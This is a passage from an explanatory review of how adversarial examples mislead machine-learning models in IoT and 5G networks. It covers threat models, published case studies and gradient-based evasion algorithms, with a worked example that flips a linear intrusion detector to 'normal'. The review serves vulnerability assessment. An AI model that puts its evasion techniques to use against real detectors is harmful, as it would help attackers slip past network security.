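# Adversarial examples against machine-learning models in IoT and 5G networks: how vulnerability is assessed and what has been found

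## Machine-learning models in IoT and 5G networks, and how inputs can mislead them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are images, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier no longer recognises after faint changes to the pixels. Models in connected devices and mobile networks have the same weakness. The internet of things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial objects with sensors and a network link, such as electricity meters, pumps and wristbands. 5G, the fifth generation of mobile network technology, has to carry traffic from billions of these objects as well as from phones. Engineers use machine learning to monitor that traffic for attacks, interpret sensor readings and radio signals, and allocate capacity. A vulnerability assessment tests how easily an attacker could mislead one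 of these models. The assessor attacks the model under stated limits and measures the damage.

### The path of one reading

A vibration sensor on a factory pump, for example, turns movement into numbers and sends them to a gateway, a small computer that collects readings from many sensors. The gateway has a 5G modem, so it connects to the mobile network as a phone does, through a base station in the radio access network (RAN). The base station forwards the data to the 5G core, which authenticates the subscriber, manages the session and passes the data to the internet. A maintenance service then stores the reading and shows it to an engineer. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* divides IoT systems into four layers along similar lines: perception (the sensors), network, middleware (storage, processing and decisions) and application. It describes middleware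 as the best place for security models because the computing power is there.

A sensor classifier may be the first model to process a reading, either on the device or later in the service. It takes in a time series, meaning readings in order of time, and outputs a label such as "healthy" or "worn bearing". A wrong label can leave a worn pump running until it breaks, or stop production unnecessarily. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) mentions other possible failures, such as wearables that misreport what the wearer is doing and seismic monitors that cause a false panic. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) covers food safety, vehicle sensors and electricity consumption.

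An intrusion detector classifies network traffic. Monitoring software condenses each exchange between two machines into a flow record that lists its duration, the ports used, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. The detector uses these numbers to label the flow normal or malicious. Missed attacks get through, and false alarms cut off working devices or waste analysts' time, so both error rates have to be very low. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that trying to meet all these demands together leaves such models open to attack. IoT networks also use related models to spot malicious software or identify devices.

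Radio-signal models take samples of the received radio wave as input. Each sample is two numbers, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components, which together give the wave's strength and phase. A modulation classifier takes a short run of samples and identifies the modulation, the scheme the transmitter used to put information onto the wave. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) used a public dataset in which each input has 128 I values and 128 Q values and the answer is one of 11 modulations. If the classifier is wrong, the network may use poor transmission settings, and a receiver that relies on the classifier cannot recover the message.

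Resource controllers decide who gets what. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, describe several.

- For network slicing, which divides a network's resources between groups of services, a model reads flow records and separates active use, such as web browsing, from background traffic, so that active users get a better slice.
- For channel prediction, a model takes past reports of signal quality and forecasts the next one, and the base station sets its transmissions accordingly.
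- For power allocation, a model takes the positions of the devices around a base station and gives out a transmit power for each.

Errors here degrade connections, including those of customers uninvolved in the attack. They also cost the operator money, since 5G contracts can guarantee a quality of service and set penalties for missing it. These examples come from research prototypes. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues found no 5G equipment with machine learning that researchers were free to test.

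Open RAN (O-RAN) gives such controllers a standard place to run. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) explains that in a traditional RAN, the measurements stay inside one vendor's proprietary equipment. Vendors and operators formed the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to open up the RAN, according to Kirana, Keyela and colleagues (2026) in *ML-Enabled Open RAN*. O-RAN splits the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit for time-critical work such as scheduling, and a centralized unit for slower functions. Open interfaces between the units let an operator buy each from a different supplier. Above them, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC) collects telemetry (measurements for each user and each cell) and runs control applications, which third parties may write. The near-real-time RIC runs xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The non-real-time RIC runs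 rApps, which work over longer periods, and handles model training and broad policy. Kirana and colleagues warn that openness and a mix of vendors can make the network easier to attack.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the model and x for its input, a list of n numbers. An adversarial example x' meets these conditions:

x' = x + δ, with f(x') ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation δ is the change made to the input, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that the assessment allows. The definition needs this limit because anyone can change a label by swapping the whole input for another. Assessors usually measure size with either the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Sadeghi and Larsson consider the Euclidean norm the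 natural choice for radio because it reflects the power of the disturbance.

Apruzzese and colleagues note that the definition also assumes the correct answer has not changed, a condition the formula leaves out. For example, if someone alters a network attack until it no longer attacks anything, a detector that labels it "normal" is right.

### Why small changes can flip a decision

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of how small input changes can mislead a model. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a label based on whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. The total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number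 of inputs. Each input changes by at most ε, but the effect on the total grows with the number of inputs. With 256 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the total rises by 1.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.08.

A model can tolerate random noise and still fail against a perturbation chosen to mislead it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed this with handwritten digits. The classifier still got about half of the digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right under chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

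Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, since near-linear behaviour makes them easier to train. Later measurements count against the strict version of this claim, which implies that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in a single region of the input space where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

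A recent proof gets by with less than exact linearity. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, which pass small filters along the input and are common for both images and radio signals. They show that, with high probability, three things hold at once:

- the network's output starts within a fixed distance of zero, the point where the label changes;
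- the output has a definite slope at that input;
- the slope barely changes nearby.

A short move down the slope (or up it, if the output is negative) therefore changes the output's sign. For an input x of d numbers, the distance required is ‖x‖/√d up to a constant factor, or about one percent of the input's norm when d is 10,000. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, and a single step along the gradient covers it. The theorem assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. The weakness can therefore appear without flawed training data, but the theorem does not establish how much training lengthens or shortens the distance.

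Another proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A change along one direction then also affects others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in toy models, changing the overlap changes robustness and changing robustness changes the overlap. In ResNet18, a full-size image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes the overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis see no consensus on the mechanism.

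An assessor can measure vulnerability without settling this question. Still, the linear argument suggests that tiny changes add up to less when a model has fewer inputs. An intrusion detector may read only a few dozen flow features, while a radio model reads 256 samples and an image model reads many thousands of values. An attacker may therefore need to make larger changes to the features they can alter in an intrusion detector.

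### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's aim

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model in use without changing the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the model's training, for instance by slipping altered samples into the training data. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, but in a live network evasion can also lead to poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an operator must keep retraining a slicing model as traffic changes. Traffic that an attacker shaped to mislead the current model can therefore end up in the training data for the next one.

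An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output a particular wrong label. For example, a targeted attack might try to make a classifier report a digital modulation (QPSK) as an analogue one (AM-DSB). Targeted attacks are usually harder, but the distinction disappears for a detector with only two labels, because each input has only one wrong label.

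### How networks differ from image recognition

Most of the theory was developed for image files, which an attacker can edit pixel by pixel, but networks rarely allow that kind of access. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) sorts radio attacks by where the perturbation enters. An attacker with direct access adds it to the classifier's input, which assumes that the attacker has already compromised the receiver. Otherwise, the perturbation must travel through the air, either as part of the transmitted signal or from a separate device, and is distorted by noise and by errors in timing and frequency. The paper describes direct access as useful for finding the worst case but less realistic as a threat.

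Attackers face a similar barrier with traffic models. In the slicing example of Apruzzese and colleagues, the attacker can send extra packets or pad them with junk, but the network assigns the IP address and the operator's equipment determines the recorded duration. The example illustrates the difference between feature space, the table of numbers a model receives, and problem space, the real packets or signals behind it. If F turns raw data x into features and f is the model, an attack in feature space adds a change δ to the features and succeeds if f(F(x) + δ) is wrong, while an attack in problem space adds δ to the raw data and succeeds if f(F(x + δ)) is wrong. A study that only alters the features can overstate the danger, because the altered features may not correspond to any real traffic.

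Visibility to the human eye is not a useful limit on changes to radio signals, because nobody looks at I and Q samples. Sadeghi and Larsson instead use a power ratio and call a perturbation imperceptible when it is no stronger than the background noise. Flowers and colleagues prefer the bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. Their attacker is a transmitter hiding from an eavesdropper, and it gains little by fooling the eavesdropper if its intended receiver can no longer read the message. For network traffic, the limits depend on the application, since the altered flow must obey the protocol and still do its job. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers look for any change that works with the resources they have, not the smallest one. If so, assessors have to justify their choice of ε, the limit on perturbation size, and a small value is not necessarily realistic.

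Anyone can submit a picture to a public image classifier and read the answer, but a model inside a 5G network sends its output to another network function, which combines it with information about other users and the state of the network. The attacker notices at most a better or worse connection, which also depends on other users nearby. Apruzzese and colleagues call this attacker "myopic", someone who can only guess at useful changes but needs only a device and a valid subscription to try them. Open RAN may weaken the protection this limited view provides, since software from outside companies already runs within the network.

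### From image files to radio and IoT

The idea of misleading a model with crafted inputs is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to models' linear behavior and introduced a fast way to produce them. Wireless researchers took up the subject in earnest in 2018, beginning with Sadeghi and Larsson. In early 2019, Flowers and colleagues still described work on attacks in their field as just beginning.

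Research on attacks against industrial sensors dates back to at least 2017, when a deep-learning framework for stealthy attacks on industrial control systems appeared, which *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) cites. An early study of IoT traffic, Ibitoye and colleagues' *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks* (2019), compared two kinds of neural network under attack, according to the survey *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019). Usama, Mitra and colleagues' *Examining Machine Learning for 5G and Beyond through an Adversarial Lens* (2020) then argued that adversarial examples also threaten 5G as a whole. IoT research has concentrated on intrusion detectors, which are the subject of 13 of the 20 IoT studies from 2019 to 2023 that *A Holistic Review* tabulates.

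### The steps of an assessment

An assessor first decides what the attacker knows and can change, then chooses attacks to match, checks that the altered traffic or signals could exist in practice, and compares the model's performance on them with its performance on unaltered data. In the workflow that Apruzzese and colleagues propose for 5G, the assessor starts by altering the raw data, runs the altered and unaltered data through the same feature extraction, trains the model and records its baseline performance, and only then attacks it. If the operator adds a defence, the assessor repeats the whole procedure, because a defence can lower accuracy when there is no attack.

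## Setting the threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that an assessment assumes. Apruzzese and colleagues write theirs under four headings (goal, knowledge, capability and strategy), and *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* uses the same four. Suppose an attacker has infected a security camera and wants to attack other machines from it without alerting the network's intrusion detector. An assessor might write:

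- Goal: the detector labels the camera's attack traffic as normal, and the traffic still does its damage.
- Knowledge: the detector probably reads flow records, so duration, packet counts and byte counts are likely features. The attacker does not know the model or its training data.
- Capability: the attacker can delay or pad the packets that the camera sends, but cannot edit the flow records or see the detector's alerts.
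- Strategy: the attacker guesses a delay and an amount of padding, then sends the altered traffic.

Changing one assumption in the threat model can change the result of the assessment. For instance, an attacker who could see the alerts could keep adjusting the padding until the alerts stopped.

An attacker's goal can be broader than causing a single wrong label. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers a vehicle that switches between states such as parking and lane keeping, with different models active in each. The attacker wants to force the vehicle into a chosen state. They know the switching rules but have only limited knowledge of the models, so the threat model assigns each manipulation a probability of success. In one example, the best policy for making the vehicle stop is to make the camera model detect a minor obstacle.

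In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) split an attacker's knowledge and capability into five "powers": access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter raw traffic or the features themselves. They consider an attack most realistic when the attacker alters raw traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

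### White-, black-, gray- and no-box access

Most studies describe the attacker's knowledge with a "box" label. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its features, and the NIST (2025) definition also includes the training data. In a mobile network, an attacker normally gets this knowledge by breaking into the base station or core component that runs the model, or with help from an insider. Even a break-in may not be enough, because a commercial detector's code can be hidden from the customer who runs it.

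A black-box attacker does not know the model but can submit inputs and see the outputs. Seeing the outputs is easy with a public cloud service but hard with an intrusion detector, which sends its alerts to an administrator. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* identifies three ways around this. If the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the attacker can check which connections get through. They can also get into the detector's logs or console, or buy the same commercial product and test it in their own lab. On the target's network, each query is also suspicious traffic, so a careful attacker has to spread the queries over days or weeks.

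Gray-box settings cover everything between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. In traffic analysis, an attacker can easily learn some of the features, since detectors tend to use similar ones. A no-box attacker cannot query the model but has the training data and can use it to train a close copy. This assumes that the data leaked or that the operator trained on data outsiders can also obtain.

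Models that run on edge devices are more exposed. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* describes a phishing detector that Google built into Chrome. Researchers knew nothing about the model at first, but they could build web pages, visit them and see whether the browser raised a warning. They worked out the algorithm, its parameters and its most important features, then disguised a malicious page so that the detector's score for it fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A classifier that runs on a wristband or a home gateway may let its owner experiment in a similar way.

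Authors do not use these labels consistently. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), a black-box attacker can access the model and its output, while NIST says only that such an attacker might be able to query the model. Usama and colleagues applied the term to an attacker who never queried the target. They made perturbations against one neural network that acts as both radio transmitter and receiver, then transferred them to another with the same architecture, so the attacker had in effect guessed the target's design correctly. A threat model is clearer if it states separately whether the attacker can query the model, how often, and whether the attacker gets back a score, a label or just a change in service.

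### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's position determines much of what they can do and learn. Someone who owns a phone or sensor controls what it sends and sees the service it gets. Someone with a nearby radio can interfere with other people's signals and can also learn a lot by listening. *FLINT* (2026) assumes a listener who transmits nothing and cannot decrypt anyone's data, but can decode the control channel on which a 5G base station announces which user gets which radio resources and how much data each transmission carries. The listener tries to infer the architecture of a model that devices in the cell are training together.

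An attacker who compromises a gateway controls the data from every device behind it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) assumes an attacker who can inject traffic into a monitored network and infer from the system's reactions whether the detector classified it as malicious.

Open RAN also gives attackers positions inside the network. A malicious xApp or rApp may read telemetry or other models' outputs and write to some of the shared data, according to *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes a partial insider, a company that runs one cell in a network shared by several operators. The company falsifies the measurements its cell reports, so a model mispredicts the quality of service users would get. The controller then sends the cell too many users, and the company collects payment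 for serving them.

Studies differ in how much of the 5G core they assume is trustworthy. *Standing Firm in 5G* (2025) treats all of it as trusted except a component that a third party may supply. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) assumes an intruder who can inject or forge control messages in the core and see the anomaly detector's scores.

| Position | Can observe | Can change | Can query the model? |
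|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an ordinary phone or sensor | Their own traffic, readings and quality of service | Their own packets, readings and reports to the base station | No, unless the model runs on the device |
| Nearby radio transmitter | Signals on the air, including scheduling announcements | The signal that reaches a receiver | No; at most sees how the network reacts |
| Holder of a compromised gateway | Data from every device behind the gateway | The same data, before the gateway forwards it | Indirectly, if the network blocks flagged traffic; freely, if the model runs on the gateway |
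| Operator of a rogue cell | The cell's own users and measurements | The measurements the cell reports | Indirectly, through the number of users the controller sends |
| Supplier of a control application | Network telemetry, possibly other applications' outputs | Shared data that the application may write | Yes, if it can read the outputs |
| Intruder in the core | Control traffic, possibly a detector's scores | Control messages | Yes, if the scores are visible |

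### The myopic attacker

The "myopic" attacker of Apruzzese and colleagues is in the first row of this table. This attacker sees only the service on their own device, not the model's prediction or the decision that a network function, such as slicing, bases on it.

The threat model separates four sets of features. With simpler letters than the paper uses, they are:

- F, all the features the model reads;
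- K, the features the attacker knows about;
- C, the features the attacker can deliberately influence;
- A, the features that actually change, including side effects.

The features an attacker can deliberately influence (C) are a subset of both the features the attacker can guess the model uses (K) and the features the attack changes (A). K and A are both subsets of the model's full feature set (F). In the slicing example, F has 13 features from flow records. The attacker can guess that the model uses addresses, ports, duration, packets and bytes (K), but can deliberately influence only packets and bytes (C). Padding the packets also changes the recorded duration and the separate byte counts for each direction, so A is larger than C. The attacker cannot predict these side effects and therefore cannot calculate the best perturbation.

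Apruzzese and colleagues argue that all the "box" threat models, such as white-box and black-box, require the attacker to have breached the 5G network. A white-box attacker needs access to the model, which is inside protected equipment, and a black-box attacker needs to see the model's output, which may be visible only from inside the network. The operator also protects the training data. An attacker who relies on the network's visible response must know that it matches the model's prediction exactly, which is hard to confirm when the network function also uses other information.

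Myopic attackers do not need a breach, but they do need a motive. Their assumed goal is to make the operator miss its contractual service guarantees. Poor service on the attacker's own phone may be enough to do this, and the attacker can add more devices to increase the damage. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the threat is greatest where a network is open to anyone, uses machine learning and has detailed service guarantees.

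### The six case studies

Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt published 5G models from public datasets and attacked each one. They altered the recorded raw data in ways a device owner could cause and did not attack a live network.

| Task | Data | Model before the attack | What the attacker does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing, from flow records | CTU13: 5.5 million flows from a real campus network | Random forest (a vote among decision trees), accuracy 0.99 | Adds up to 300 random bytes to packets from six devices | Strong for three devices, slight for the other three |
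| Channel prediction, from radio and traffic measurements | ElasticMon: 27,000 synthetic samples | Random forest, accuracy 0.95 | Reports a false signal strength, or raises packet and byte counts | Large drop from false signal strength; none from packets or bytes alone |
| Channel prediction, from past reports | Irish 5G: 2,400 samples from a real operator | LSTM, a neural network for sequences | Sends one false report a minute | Errors build up, most when the false value is zero |
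| Modulation recognition | RML2016.10a: 120,000 synthetic signals | Random forest, accuracy 0.82; deep network, 0.72 | Disturbs 25, 50 or 100 of the 256 input values | Both fail under strong disturbance; the deep network suffers more |
| Power allocation | PA-mMIMO: 335,000 simulated samples, each with 20 users | Deep network | Reports a false position for one user | Other users in the cell lose 3–20% of their spectral efficiency |
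| Slicing, from service requirements | DeepSlice: 63,000 synthetic samples | Deep network, accuracy 1.00 | Changes the day and hour of use | None |

In the first slicing case, more than 95% of the flows were background traffic, so labelling every flow as background would have been more than 95% accurate. The F1 score for active connections, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was lower, at 0.81. The researchers also tested poisoning by putting the altered flows into the training data for the next version of the model. Performance across the whole network began to fall once they had replaced half of the six devices' flows. Replaced flows made up only 1–5% of the training data over the range they tested.

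The attack on past channel reports shows how a few false values can affect many predictions. The model makes a prediction every second from the last 30 reports, so one false report is an input to 30 predictions, and one false report a minute affects half of all predictions. The model also keeps learning from the reports it receives, which can carry the error further.

In the power allocation case, the model gave the right answer for the position that the attacker reported, but the attacker was somewhere else. The attacker gained about 3% in spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of bandwidth, to its neighbours' detriment. A conventional formula would also have allocated power wrongly if given the same false position. This case is therefore better evidence that the wireless network relies too heavily on its users' reports than that the neural network is fragile. When an attack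 uses false signal-strength or channel reports, an assessor can distinguish between these two problems by checking whether a perfect model would also have failed.

#### Comparison with stronger attackers

For modulation recognition, Apruzzese and colleagues compared their results with two earlier studies of attacks on deep networks. Usama and colleagues used a white-box attack that could change the input freely, and it did severe damage. *Over-the-Air adversarial attacks on Deep Learning-based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) restricted the attacker to signals sent over the air. Its black-box attack did much less damage, and the damage grew as the attacker learned more about the victim's channel. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different sets of modulations (six, eight and 11).

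For power allocation, the myopic attack can be compared with the one in Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial attacks on Deep Learning-based power allocation in a massive MIMO network* (2021), where the attacker could change the reported positions of all 20 users. Shifts of centimetres cut spectral efficiency by up to 60% with white-box access and 20% with black-box access. The myopic attacker controlled one user and cut the worst-hit neighbour's spectral efficiency by about 20%. Apruzzese and colleagues found the similarity to the black-box result surprising. One likely reason for it is that their attacker moved the reported position much further, by up to 300 units on the simulated map.

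#### The case that resisted

In the second slicing case, the model used features such as the packet delay budget, the delay a service can tolerate, to choose a slice. A phone owner can choose when to connect but cannot change these requirements, and no attempt succeeded.

The model was safe from outsiders because of their limited access, but an insider who could change the base station's settings was more successful. Altering the delay budget lowered accuracy even at low intensity, although altering the packet loss rate alone had no effect. Retraining the model on altered examples gave little protection. Removing both features stopped the attack, but lowered accuracy without any attack from 1.00 to about 0.67.

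Apruzzese and colleagues count five of the six systems as broken. They do not claim that every deployed model is vulnerable, and they tested one model per task, except for modulation recognition. Several telecom companies told them that the attacks were feasible. TechTarget went further and reported that a myopic attack can take down a 5G setup, but tests on datasets cannot show that.

### How strong an attacker to assume

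Good evidence indicates that real attackers use simple methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites research in which academics and industry staff could not find a real attacker who used a model's gradients, the basis of most white-box attacks. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among these, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Simple methods can also be effective. In a 2019 test by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, which *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* singles out as realistic, an attacker who knew only some of a detector's features cut its detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

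Testing against a strong attacker is also useful because a model can pass a weak test without being robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Some defences had only made the usual attack algorithms fail, and other algorithms still found adversarial examples. Usama and colleagues therefore advise assessors always to include the strongest known attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly uses a white-box attacker that it calls "intentionally generous". A detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less and can make the same changes.

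White-box tests usually give the attacker full knowledge but a small perturbation budget, while a myopic attacker has little knowledge but may make large changes. The harm measured in a small-budget test is therefore not an upper limit on the harm a myopic attacker can do, as the power allocation comparison suggests. To find the worst case, an assessor has to assume an attacker who has full knowledge and can make the largest changes that are physically possible.

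Secrecy is also weak support for a safety claim. A competitor or criminal can buy a commercial detector, and an intruder who reaches a vendor's training data could use it against all the vendor's customers. A myopic attacker may also get more useful feedback than is assumed in the threat model. With six devices, they could alter the traffic of three and compare the service each group receives over several weeks. The six case studies do not test this. The myopic threat model is most convincing as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against an attacker who has only a phone and a guess about how it works is a problem for the operator even if nobody breaches the network.

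Later work has adopted the criticism of white-box attacks more than the myopic model. *PLAA* (2026) calls white-box attacks on intrusion detectors unrealistic and assumes an attacker who knows neither the features nor the model, which is even less than a myopic attacker knows. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which uses 5G data, still divides attacks into white-box and black-box. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* divides them into white-box, gray-box and black-box, and treats white-box attacks as the upper limit of the damage. Open RAN is a more serious challenge to Apruzzese and colleagues, because the supplier of an xApp can legitimately get some of the internal access that they treat as a breach.

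## Choosing attack algorithms

An attack algorithm searches for a perturbation δ that changes the model's output and stays within the attacker's limits. How it can search depends on the access the threat model gives the attacker. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate whether to raise or lower each input value. One who sees only scores or labels has to work this out by querying the model, and one who sees neither parameters nor outputs has to prepare the attack on a different model.

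Most of these algorithms can change any input number freely, so in a network the assessor has to restrict them to the features the attacker can change.

### One gradient step

Training a neural network relies on a loss function, L, which is large when the model's output is far from the correct answer y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L(x, y), lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. An attacker can follow it to make the model worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

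x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function reduces each gradient component to +1 or −1, so every input value changes by exactly ε. The attacker needs white-box access and one gradient calculation.

Take a linear detector that reads three scaled features of a flow. Its weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, its bias is −0.5, and it labels a flow malicious if the score is above zero. A flow with features (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) gets this score:

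0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.28

The detector correctly labels it malicious. To hide the flow, FGSM lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.2, the features become (0.8, 0.6, 0.4):

0.8 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.04

The label flips to normal. The score falls by 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6 for each unit of ε, so the attack reaches the boundary at ε = 0.28/1.6 = 0.175.

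Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its score into a probability, meaning that no other perturbation with the same limit on each feature would lower the score further. In their test on handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.25 per pixel raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a neural network, FGSM is only an approximation because the gradient changes with the input.

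### Repeated steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single long step with many short ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) recalculates the gradient each time:

x₀ = x, then xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, the clipping function returns it to that limit. The function also keeps each number in its valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. For pixels valued from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and took slightly more steps than they needed to reach the limit. On 50,000 photographs, BIM fooled an image classifier more often than FGSM did when ε was below 48.

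An attacker can also use the same method to try to make the model predict a chosen label t. The attacker lowers the loss for t by subtracting the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on a model with 1,000 labels may only make it mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts this into a more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as an optimisation problem:

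maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

After every step, projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the perturbation with the nearest one in S, the set of allowed perturbations, such as those with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. In practice, PGD differs from the basic iterative method (BIM) mainly in that it starts from a random perturbation in S, and the assessor repeats it from several such starting points.

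Restarts guard against an unlucky starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments cannot rule out a rare perturbation that does far more damage, and they used images, not traffic or radio signals. On the linear detector, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient never changes.

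### The smallest change that works

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to maximize the model's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, usually measured by Euclidean norm. All five attacks need the model's gradients.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the linear case, where a formula gives the answer. For a score f(x) with weights w, the shortest route to the boundary is:

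δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the example, ‖w‖² is 0.98 and DeepFool's perturbation δ is (−0.229, 0.143, −0.086), with a Euclidean norm of 0.283. FGSM's perturbation at its threshold of 0.175 has a norm of 0.303. DeepFool's is shorter because it changes the heavily weighted features more, while FGSM changes all three by the same amount.

For a neural network, DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, moves the input to where that linear version would equal zero, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the input crosses the boundary. With more than two labels, it calculates the distance to each rival label at every step and moves toward the nearest. On one classifier of handwritten digits, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 20, but FGSM needed perturbations about five times as large. Moosavi-Dezfooli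 and colleagues also found that on some datasets FGSM failed on part of the data however large they made ε.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), weighs the size of the change against success:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

For this attack, f is the gap between the highest score of any other label and the score of the target label t, or zero if t already has the highest score. If c is too small, the solution leaves the label unchanged. If c is too large, the perturbation can be bigger than necessary. The attack solves the problem for several values of c and searches for the smallest one that succeeds. For the linear detector, f is the malicious score or zero, whichever is larger. The smallest c that works is 0.57, and the solution is the same as DeepFool's.

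This rule for c does not always give the best perturbation on real networks. In tests on handwritten digits, 70% of its perturbations were within 5% of the best one found, and 98% were within 30%.

Inputs must also stay in their valid range, here 0 to 1. The attack writes each altered input as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which is always between 0 and 1, and searches over v. The optimiser can therefore change v in any direction, and no clipping is needed. The attack is slow because each value of c requires a new search with many gradient calculations.

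### Changing only a few features

If an attacker controls only two or three features but can change them a lot, the number of features changed, known as the L0 distance, is a suitable measure of the change's size. In the linear example, lowering the first feature alone from 1.0 to just under 0.65 is enough. This is twice the change FGSM makes to any one feature, but it leaves the other two unchanged.

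The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes this choice for a neural network. For every pair of features, it calculates two numbers:

- a, how much the target label's score rises as both features increase;
- b, how much the combined score of all other labels changes.

JSMA considers only feature pairs for which a is positive and b is negative, and changes the pair with the largest value of −a × b. It then recalculates and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its limit on altered features. This search is greedy, choosing the best pair at each step without looking ahead, so it may miss a smaller set of features that would work together. JSMA also needs white-box access.

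### Attacks that use scores

An attacker who can read the model's score can estimate the gradient by trying nearby inputs. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) tests one feature at a time. If g is the score that the attacker wants to lower, the estimated slope for feature i is:

(g(x + h·eᵢ) − g(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

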